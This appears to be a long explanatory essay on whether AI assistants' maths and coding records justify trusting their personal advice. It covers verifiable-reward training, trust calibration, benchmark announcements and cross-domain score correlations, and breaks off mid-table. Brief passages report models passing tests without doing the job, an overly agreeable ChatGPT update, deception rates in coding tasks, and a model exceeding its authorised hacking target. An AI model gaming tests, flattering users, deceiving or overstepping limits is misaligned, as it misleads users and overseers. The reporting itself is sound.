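# Trusting AI advice because AI is good at maths and coding

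## Advice that can be checked and advice that cannot

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have produced their most striking results in mathematics and programming, where someone can test an answer against an agreed standard within minutes. People also ask them about their health, families, companies and government policies, and on those subjects they often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one before acting on it. A strong record in mathematics and code may or may not be a good reason to follow the same assistant's advice on a marriage or a merger, but people may follow that advice either way.

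Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix her firm's payroll script, and later asks it whether she should leave her husband. She can test the script within a minute by running it on last month's figures and seeing whether the totals match. If they don't, she has lost a minute and can ask again. The answer about her marriage is fluent and leans towards leaving. She can check parts of it, such as how courts in her country usually divide a house, but she can't check the advice itself. It rests only on her side of the story, and if she follows it, she will learn over the following weeks and years what leaving is like but never find out what would have happened if she had stayed.

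Conversations like hers are fairly common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships. The researchers worked from transcripts, so they could not see what people did next or whom they would have asked instead. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not answer "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through. That was a design goal, and it does not settle how much the user will rely on the considerations the assistant lists.

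An unusual experiment offers some evidence on whether people in her position should leave. The economist Steven Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, recruited people who could not make up their minds about a decision and had them flip a coin. *Randomised experiment*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports 22,500 flips, with follow-ups after two and six months. On important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make one, and they were happier six months later than those whose coin came up for staying put. *To Change, or Not to Change?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that those who made a change reported being no worse off after two months and much better off after six, so a study that stopped at two months would have missed most of the effect. Levitt could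 detect the effect only because thousands of people had been randomly sorted into two groups. The programmer has one marriage and no comparison group, and she can learn little about her own husband from an average over strangers.

### From a proof to a moral choice

Most advice falls somewhere between the payroll script and the marriage.

| What the person asks for | The check | Delay | Cost of checking | What the check misses |
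|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A proof-checking program goes through every step | Seconds to minutes | Almost nothing to run; a good deal to put the proof into the checker's language | Whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematician had in mind; faults in the checker |
| A program with tests | The tests run and pass or fail | Seconds to hours | Little to run; hours or days to write good tests | Every case for which nobody wrote a test |
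| A diagnosis | A biopsy, a scan, the response to treatment, the course of the illness | Days to years | Money, discomfort, sometimes danger | Patients who recover or disappear before anyone confirms the cause |
| A business strategy | Later sales and profits | Years | Most of the investment | What the rejected strategy would have earned; luck |
| A moral choice | No agreed test; argument, other people's judgement, one's own later view | Possibly for ever | Often the choice itself, which nobody can undo | Whether the standard behind the judgement is the right one |

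Even the top row of the table involves some trust. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, the project that maintains a standard library of problems for theorem-proving software, treats proof checking as a problem of relying on other systems. It recommends relying on weak systems that handle only small steps, because those are easier to trust, and having different systems check one another's work. The systems could still all be wrong at once, but that is a small worry compared with anything lower in the table.

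With programs, the gap between passing a test and doing the job is wider and more practical. *TritonRL*, a 2025 paper on training models to write code for graphics processors, notes that tests often fail to cover unusual cases or the full requirements, so a model can produce code that passes without doing the job. For example, a payroll program may produce the right totals for last month and the wrong ones in February.

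The results of strategic advice arrive late and are weak evidence of its quality. A chief executive who enters a new market on an AI assistant's advice and makes money does not know whether the advice was good or the whole market rose. Everyday advice can also be hard to check. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a second to propose and years to test on a general population. He contrasts it with a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check.

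Whether advice can be checked also depends on who is checking. Economists separate facts that a court could establish from facts that it could not. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?*, a blog post on that distinction, gives rain and discouragement as examples. An insurer can sell cover against rain, but nobody sells cover against feeling discouraged, even though the discouraged person may be quite sure of the feeling. Much of what makes leaving a marriage right or wrong for someone is similarly hard for outsiders to verify. She may come to know that she regrets leaving, but nobody else could reliably judge the advice by her regret.

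A task's place in the table can also vary from person to person. Wei points out that work done beforehand can make checking easy, such as preparing an answer key for a competition problem in mathematics or a thorough set of tests for code. Without tests, an office manager who can't read code has to accept the payroll script on faith until an employee complains.

### Why training favours work that a program can check

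The difference between checkable and uncheckable work affects how developers build the systems, and not just how people use them. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and code comes from a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to two papers of 2024, on the models DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. A verifiable reward is a training signal that an automatic check computes from the model's answer. The method goes roughly like this:

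1. Developers collect problems that come with a correct answer or a set of tests.
2. The model produces several attempts at each problem.
3. A program scores every attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more probable and attempts like the failures less so. Then the cycle starts again with more problems.

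If two attempts out of eight pass, the adjustment favours those two over the other six. If none pass, there is nothing to favour, and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, identifies this scarcity of successes as the main difficulty of the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

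$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the reference answer, and "verify" is the score from the checking program, so the first term falls as the share of passes rises. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, drifts away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the drift counts. The checking program's score is the formula's only measure of an answer's quality, so the formula doesn't measure whether the answer is wise, kind, or good for the person who asked.

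The checking program has its own faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model may solve a mathematical problem but lose the point because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format. The textbook says a reward need not be perfect, only reliable enough that pursuing it improves performance on the real task. Rewards in mathematics and code often meet that standard. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, stresses that a program also gives the same answer the same score every time, immediately and at nearly no cost.

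Wei proposes "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By his account, a task is verifiable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track real quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. People don't agree on what a good answer to "Should I leave my husband?" would be, and the question meets the other conditions about as poorly.

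When advice cannot be checked, developers mostly train models on people's preferences. They collect judgements about which of several answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. This teaches the model what people prefer when they read an answer, which is not the same as what turns out well for them. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. It afterwards wrote about measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment.

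The boundary between advice that can be checked and advice that cannot is moving somewhat. *CAPE* (2025), a paper on training methods, reports work by Su and colleagues in which different models largely agreed on whether an answer was right in medicine, chemistry, economics and education when they had an expert's reference answer to compare it with. So developers can train a model on medical questions with an answer key, even though the patient who later uses the model has no key. *rethinking verifiability*, a blog essay, makes the same distinction between problems that include their own test and problems that can be checked only with privileged information. However, an expert's reference answer is still the expert's opinion, and agreement among models is weaker evidence than a patient's recovery.

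Verifier's law is a claim about how easy it is to train AI on a task. It does not imply that a model's advice on marriages is bad, since the model has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing on the subject. But the property that makes a task easy to train on also makes it easy to score. Developers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. Wei notes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past decade meet his first four conditions. The public record of what AI can do therefore comes overwhelmingly from the top two rows of the table, and would look much the same whether the advice in the lower rows was excellent or poor.

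### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard terms come from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The narrower sense of trust that matters most here is a person's belief that a system will perform well on a task, and reliance is acting on its output. Either can occur without the other. A person may trust a system but not use it because setting it up takes too long, or she may say she doubts a chatbot's advice to end her marriage but act on it by looking for a flat the next day.

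Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See add functional specificity, the degree to which a person trusts a system's functions separately rather than trusting the whole system equally. The programmer may judge accurately how often the assistant's code works. If she assumes its views on her husband are right just as often, her trust has low functional specificity, and her trust in those views will be well calibrated only by luck.

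Trust transfer is a change in a person's trust on one task caused by what they saw or heard of performance on another. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) asked 32 participants to rate their trust in a robot before and after watching it succeed or fail at two tasks. Trust changed most for tasks of the kind they had watched, but it also changed for other kinds. For example, seeing the robot pick up objects affected their trust in its ability to find its way around a room. The study is direct evidence that people transfer trust between tasks, though the sample was small and robot tasks in a laboratory flat are very different from marital advice.

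Anyone deciding how far to rely on AI advice they cannot check needs to know what the record in mathematics and code shows, how much weight it should carry in judging other advice, and how much weight people give it. People may give it too much or too little. If skill in different domains tends to go together, a good record justifies some trust in other advice. People may still trust that advice too much because of the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the ratings of unrelated ones. They may also act on that trust because of automation bias, the habit of following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence.

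In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract, and that the trust is warranted only if the system's real ability to keep that contract causes it. They propose testing this by measuring the trust, changing the system's ability, for example by handicapping it, and measuring the trust again. If the trust does not change, it was unwarranted. One of their examples is a user who trusts a model's predictions because it has an attractive interface. Models with better interfaces may well make better predictions too, since both cost money, but making the predictions worse would not change this user's trust.

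If someone secretly made the programmer's assistant much worse at relationship advice but left its coding alone, her payroll script would still work, the paragraphs about her husband would still be fluent, and she would probably trust them as much as before. On this definition, her trust is unwarranted. A defender of the assistant could reply that a single general ability might produce both the good code and the good advice, so damage to that ability would show up in the code too and her trust would fall. The reply is sound if one ability does produce both, but that claim needs evidence.

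Jacovi, Miller and colleagues also set three conditions that a test score must meet before it can support trust. The test cases must resemble the cases on which the person will depend, the world must not have changed much since the test, and a good score must imply the ability in question. A benchmark of competition mathematics largely meets these conditions as a guide to how well an AI does competition mathematics, but as a guide to its marriage advice it fails the first, and there is no evidence that it meets the third.

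Unwarranted trust can still be at an appropriate level, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such trust without clear evidence to support it. If the assistant's advice on marriages is very good, the programmer will come to no harm from trusting it, but she would have no warning if the next version were worse.

Too little trust is also an error, and both kinds of error have had bad results. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. With advice, the harm from too little trust depends on what other help the person has. Anthropic's researchers found that some users had turned to Claude because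 they could not reach or afford a professional. If someone has a question about a medicine and no doctor to ask, ignoring a correct answer can do as much damage as believing a wrong one.

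## What a maths or coding result shows, and how it is announced

Someone who reads that an AI has won gold at a mathematics contest is usually reading a journalist's summary of a company's summary of a test. Details drop out at both steps, and some of them change what the result means. Five questions recover most of them:

1. What did the system have to do? Writing out a full proof is a different task from producing a number that a program can compare with the right one.
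2. Who graded the answers: the developer, people whom the developer chose, or the people who run the test?
3. What help did the system have? This covers software tools, hints, computing time and the number of attempts, and also whether the version that took the test is the version on sale.
4. Could the developer have trained the system on the problems, or on close relatives of them?
5. What does the announcement claim beyond the score?

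### Two gold medals in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, worth 42 points in total, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI had scored 35 points by solving every problem except the sixth. That was enough for a gold medal, which about 8% of contestants receive.

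OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each proof independently and then agree on a score, according to a statement by its researcher Alexander Wei that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. Google gave its answers to IMO coordinators, who mark the students' work, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). A month earlier, Joseph Myers had written on a Lean community forum (2025) that fair marking would require the coordinators who had marked the human answers to a problem to mark the AI's as well, and the AI to decide for itself which of its attempts to submit. Google's procedure roughly meets the first condition, but OpenAI's does not.

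Even Google's grading is open to dispute. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of that year's graders, calls any claim that AI solutions were "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few individual coordinators is not marking through the contest's official channels. However, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points in Google's own announcement. A note at the foot of the announcement says that the IMO's review did not extend to Google's system or processes. Dolinar also says in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that the IMO could not validate how much computing the companies used, whether any human was involved, or whether the results could be reproduced. So there is good evidence that Google's five proofs are right, but much weaker evidence about how the system produced them.

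Google gave its system help that students don't get: extra training in theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access, but team member Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that the team had extended its thinking time to hours, with surprising gains. Many such systems also write several solutions and pick the best, which Scientific American compares to a group of students working separately and handing in only the strongest answer. Neither model was the assistant the public was using. The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI had no plans to release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

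The results do well on the fourth question, because the problems were new that month and the models can't have memorised the answers. It is less clear how hard the problems were. Before the contest, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had warned that the starting point was already high, since a specialised Google system had solved four of the six problems in 2024. Epoch AI later published a problem-by-problem assessment, whose author thought that the five easier problems needed only skills that existing models had already shown, while the sixth needed almost every olympiad skill at once. If so, the same models could have missed gold, and the headlines, on a slightly harder paper. But one improvement did not depend on the paper's difficulty. In 2024 experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google's systems, which then took two to three days. In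 2025 the model read the problems as the students did and finished within the students' time limit.

The laboratories cite their methods as the reason to read more into the medals. Wei said that OpenAI had reached its result "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. His colleague Noam Brown said that the team had found techniques that help with tasks that are hard to verify. This argument has some force, because Epoch AI had noted that the training behind these models' mathematical skill relies heavily on problems with short answers, and a proof several pages long has no short answer for a program to compare. If a developer can train for proofs anyway, verifier's law is less limiting than it seemed. However, three medallists could still read each proof and agree on whether it was correct, which no three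 people could do for advice about a marriage. OpenAI also described its method only in outline, and Google's extra mathematical training makes its system a weaker example of generality. Only testing the advice itself would show whether the same methods improve it.

Readers could come away with very different ideas of the same 35-point result, depending on which news report they read. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, opened its report by saying humans had beaten the AI models, because five students scored full marks. iPhone in Canada's *Google Gemini Deep Think Wins Gold at IMO 2025* (2025) described "deeper strides toward true artificial general intelligence". Two articles can't show which kind of coverage was more common.

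### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (the owner of the social network RedNote), announced that their models had scored full marks at that year's olympiad in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an AFP report, the companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had a fixed time to answer. Xiaohongshu said that nobody had intervened and that the IMO's organisers had received the solutions for grading. If so, the grading was better than OpenAI's in 2025. But the scores come from the companies themselves, and people discuss olympiad problems online soon after the exam, so readers would also need to know whether the models had internet access.

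Xiaohongshu said that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's "official judging process", a phrase AFP attributes only to Xiaohongshu. *AI Makes History With Perfect Score at World's Toughest Mathematics Competition*, Ogunsina's article in the Nigerian newspaper *Leadership*, reports that both Xiaohongshu and Huawei claimed a perfect score under official judging, whereas AFP's report does not specify who graded Huawei's model.

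The interpretation of the scores shifted in a similar way. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said on LinkedIn that he had given the problems to four other AI models and that all of them had scored 42. AFP mentions no independent grading of his test. Das concluded that the frontier of AI had "moved well past IMO math", which is a remark about mathematics. The French technology site KultureGeek quoted the remark in *Des IA décrochent un score parfait à un célèbre concours de mathématiques*, which presents the result as a sign of broader problem-solving abilities that transfer to other domains. Neither the scores nor Das's remark is evidence of such abilities.

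Six weeks earlier, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) had reported in *Nature* on First Proof, a set of ten problems that the models had not seen before. The best model scored 6 out of 10, short of what top mathematicians can do. The two stories are compatible because the systems were given different tasks. Olympiad problems are very hard for school students, but their setters already have solutions, and the problems are a poor guide to the work of professional mathematicians.

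### FrontierMath and its moving numbers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. A program can check the final answers, and Epoch AI keeps the problems unpublished so that they don't end up in training data. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. At the unveiling, o3 scored just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%, according to Epoch AI. The funding doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but readers and some of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know how closely the company with the most impressive score was connected to the test.

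The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model. The two figures come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI issued a corrected version in between. Corrections can raise scores without any change in the models, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the test's own answer is wrong. Comparing models on the corrected set alone is safer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 73.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 97.6% for Astra.

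OpenAI changed some of these figures after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's own score stayed the same, so for a while its lead looked much bigger. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run, but this score fell by almost ten. Two researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less suspicious, since test set-ups often change in the last days before a launch, but he wanted companies to state what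 had changed whenever they revise a figure. Some of OpenAI's revisions also helped Anthropic, by raising the scores of two Claude models on a health benchmark.

The announcement also contains a different kind of evidence, which is in some ways better than a percentage. Mathematicians have long tried to show that prime numbers keep occurring close together however far one counts. The best result had been that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the number to 240. OpenAI says that Astra helped lower it to 186, and has published the proof. Any expert can check the proof without trusting OpenAI's graders, and the model can't have memorised a result that nobody had found before. Outsiders can't easily tell, however, how much Astra contributed.

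### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score depends on how few moves a system needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. The ARC Prize Foundation, the benchmark's creator, tested Astra with two versions of the harness, the software that determines what information a model receives and keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features.

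OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also cut off the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled.

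| Model and games | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | No figure in the launch announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Each harness is useful for a different purpose. Someone comparing companies' models needs them tested under the same conditions. Someone who wants to know how Astra behaves in ChatGPT may learn more from the higher score, because ChatGPT uses those memory features too. But OpenAI's launch table printed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and explained Astra's settings only in a footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump, and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated the unfair one. Buntz (2026)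 got this right on launch day by putting both results in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

OpenAI also says that its published scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across several settings for how long the model reasons. The setting made little difference with OpenAI's memory features, where ARC Prize's six runs all scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, but a large difference with the standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. A customer who chose a lower setting could get a much worse system than the published score suggests, and might not save money, since the top-scoring run with the standard harness was also the cheapest.

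### Coding scores

OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra leads on three of the six coding measures in OpenAI's launch table. On the other three, at least one Anthropic model is ahead, but never by much more than a point. On a test called DeepSWE, Astra scored 74.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%. Several companies' models therefore seem about equally good at these tests. OpenAI also ran Astra on one of the benchmarks, FrontierCode, with written instructions to avoid needless test files and follow the conventions of the existing code. It says the instructions resemble those in its coding product and that it did not tune them for the test.

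Training on the answers is a particular worry with code, because so many programs, faults and repairs are public. OpenAI addressed this openly in one case. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known security flaws in software into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. Since the model might have learned about old flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and Sol, which had scored 78.5% on the original, scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or familiarity may have inflated the earlier scores, and we can't tell which from these figures. Astra is well ahead of Sol either way. But someone who had seen only the 100% would have expected far too much of the model on new flaws, which are what a security team mostly worries about.

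Presentation can mislead even when the underlying scores are sound. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 as having "PhD-level" expertise, and its launch video included a faulty chart for SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real faults in software. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI later corrected the height of a bar in that chart. It also replaced a chart of how often the model was deceptive in coding tasks with one that gave a rate of 16.5% for GPT-5. The "PhD-level" label can also mislead, because a doctorate is evidence of competence in one subject, and people who hold one aren't known to give better advice on personal matters such as marriage.

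### From a score to "AGI"

The largest claim anyone made about these results was that Astra amounts to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This claim would matter most to someone deciding whether to take an AI's advice, because it covers every domain.

The headlines were bolder than the statements they reported. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) took its title from the closing words of a briefing by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He also said there that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Gizmodo quotes him more cautiously, as calling it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has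 Arrived* (2026) correctly attributed the claim to Brockman but left out his hedging. Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI.

ARC Prize, whose test supplied the most quoted number, thinks Astra is a major advance but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The Next Web quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying there was not yet enough evidence to call the model AGI.

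A less prominent claim in OpenAI's announcement may matter more to ordinary users. It says they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". As evidence, OpenAI cites a test in which it gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and measured how often they went beyond the target they were allowed to attack. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. That is a real improvement in keeping within limits. When the programmer with the payroll script asks about her husband, she hopes for something she would also call judgment, but a test of unauthorised hacking doesn't measure it.

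## How far skill in one domain predicts skill in another

Models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, which is the best argument for letting a maths result raise one's trust in an AI's other advice. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks order the same models and run from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that the better of two models in one category will also be better in another about three times out of four.

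So if the programmer were choosing between two assistants and knew only their maths scores, she should expect the one with the higher score to be better at coding and science questions too. Whether she should also expect it to give better advice about her husband depends on why scores in maths, coding and science are correlated. To decide whether to follow that advice, she also needs to know how good it has to be.

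### Looking for a general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible. Factor analysis, the technique that grew out of this work, estimates how few underlying abilities could account for a table of scores. Researchers who apply it to AI treat the models as the people and the benchmarks as the mental tests:

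1. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and restate every score as a number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average.
2. They calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. They find the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. If the weights are all positive and of similar size, they usually interpret this sum as a general ability.
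4. They remove it and look for a second weighted sum in what remains, then a third.

Strictly speaking, steps 3 and 4 describe principal component analysis, a similar method that some researchers use instead of factor analysis. Factor analysis also allows for measurement error in each benchmark.

The figure that researchers quote most is the share of all the variation in scores that the first component accounts for. If there are $K$ benchmarks and every pair correlates at $r$, the share is

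$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The share of variation attributed to a general ability is 20% even for five unrelated benchmarks, and 60% for five that correlate at 0.5. The 60% figure may therefore sound more impressive than the correlations behind it.

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors fitted the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension, and the basic skill of predicting the next word in a text. The maths tasks belonged mainly to the reasoning factor, while summarising news articles and answering questions about a book belonged to comprehension. Reasoning and comprehension correlated at 0.51. Advice about a marriage presumably relies heavily on comprehension, so these figures suggest that a maths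 score would be only a moderate guide to the quality of that advice. The sample was small, though, and the true correlation between the two factors could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.73.

A much larger sample gave a stronger result for general ability. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores for 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates, and analysed the remaining 591. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. The test most closely tied to that factor covered algebra and statistics, and scores on it correlated at 0.84 with scores on law, business ethics and philosophy, and at 0.86 with scores on health.

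Those two correlations are about as high as a defender of the programmer's trust could hope for, but the ethics and health tests were multiple-choice exams, so they measure whether a model can pick the answer an examiner would mark correct. The study did not ask models for advice and track the results. The correlation also depended on the maths test used, and scores on a set of elementary maths questions correlated at only 0.55 with scores on the ethics test.

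In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models on eight benchmarks and found that the first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. They then used such components, calculated from simple tests of weaker models, to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would do at tasks in which a model takes a series of actions. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the predictions could have failed. Skill at one kind of work can therefore help predict skill at quite a different kind, at least where both have been scored.

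The general factor may have weakened since then. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) repeated the analysis separately for models released in different periods, using the same four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models that work through a problem at length before answering. If the trend is real, a maths score is a poorer guide to other skills than it used to be. But the last group contains only four models, so one unusual model could account for the drop, and Krakauer says the data are too few to confirm it.

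The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare models over time, assumes that one number per model is enough. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula has no separate term for skill at maths or coding, so two models with the same $C_m$ should get the same score on any given benchmark.

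An AI model's scores in one domain predict its scores in another fairly well, but not perfectly, even between maths and coding. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in scores. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on a second, much weaker component, and they tend to be good at operating software and less good at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in most generations of Claude, although two recent versions had nearly closed the gap in maths.

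### Why the scores go together

Much of the correlation comes from comparing very unequal models. As Epoch AI points out, a model from 2019 will be behind one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so tests that include both will rank them in the same order. Size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that openly available models' scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. When he removed the part of each score predictable from model size, the average fell to 0.48.

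The higher correlation applies when you know nothing else about two models, because a maths score is then partly a clue to their size. This year's leading assistants are all large and recent, so the lower correlation is probably more accurate for choosing between them. Small differences at the top of a maths leaderboard are therefore a weak reason to prefer one assistant's advice.

It is harder to explain why bigger and newer models are better at everything at once. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers do all of it because customers want all the abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch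 AI sees Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent case and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence, but considers neither decisive.

In the deep case, good code is evidence of an ability the model also needs to answer the programmer's question about her husband. In the contingent case, good code is evidence that the developer worked on code. The model could then be much worse in a domain without scores than the correlations among scored domains suggest, unless it has learned enough about that domain from human writing.

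The existing tables can't show how well skill in maths predicts skill in domains that have no scores. Epoch AI's index also omits some domains that do have ratings, because it needs scores between 0 and 1 and so excludes benchmarks that rate models through head-to-head comparisons. The 0.68 correlation therefore covers only skills that somebody has found a way to score. Nobody has measured the correlation between skill at maths and skill at giving marriage advice.

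### Training a model on maths alone

An experiment can get closer to the cause than a table of correlations. If a developer trains a model only on maths and it then improves at other things, the improvement must come from the maths training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had not yet had any training as an assistant. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. They trained another by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, in this case correct ones by a larger model. Both copies trained on the same maths problems. The scores are percentages:

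| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
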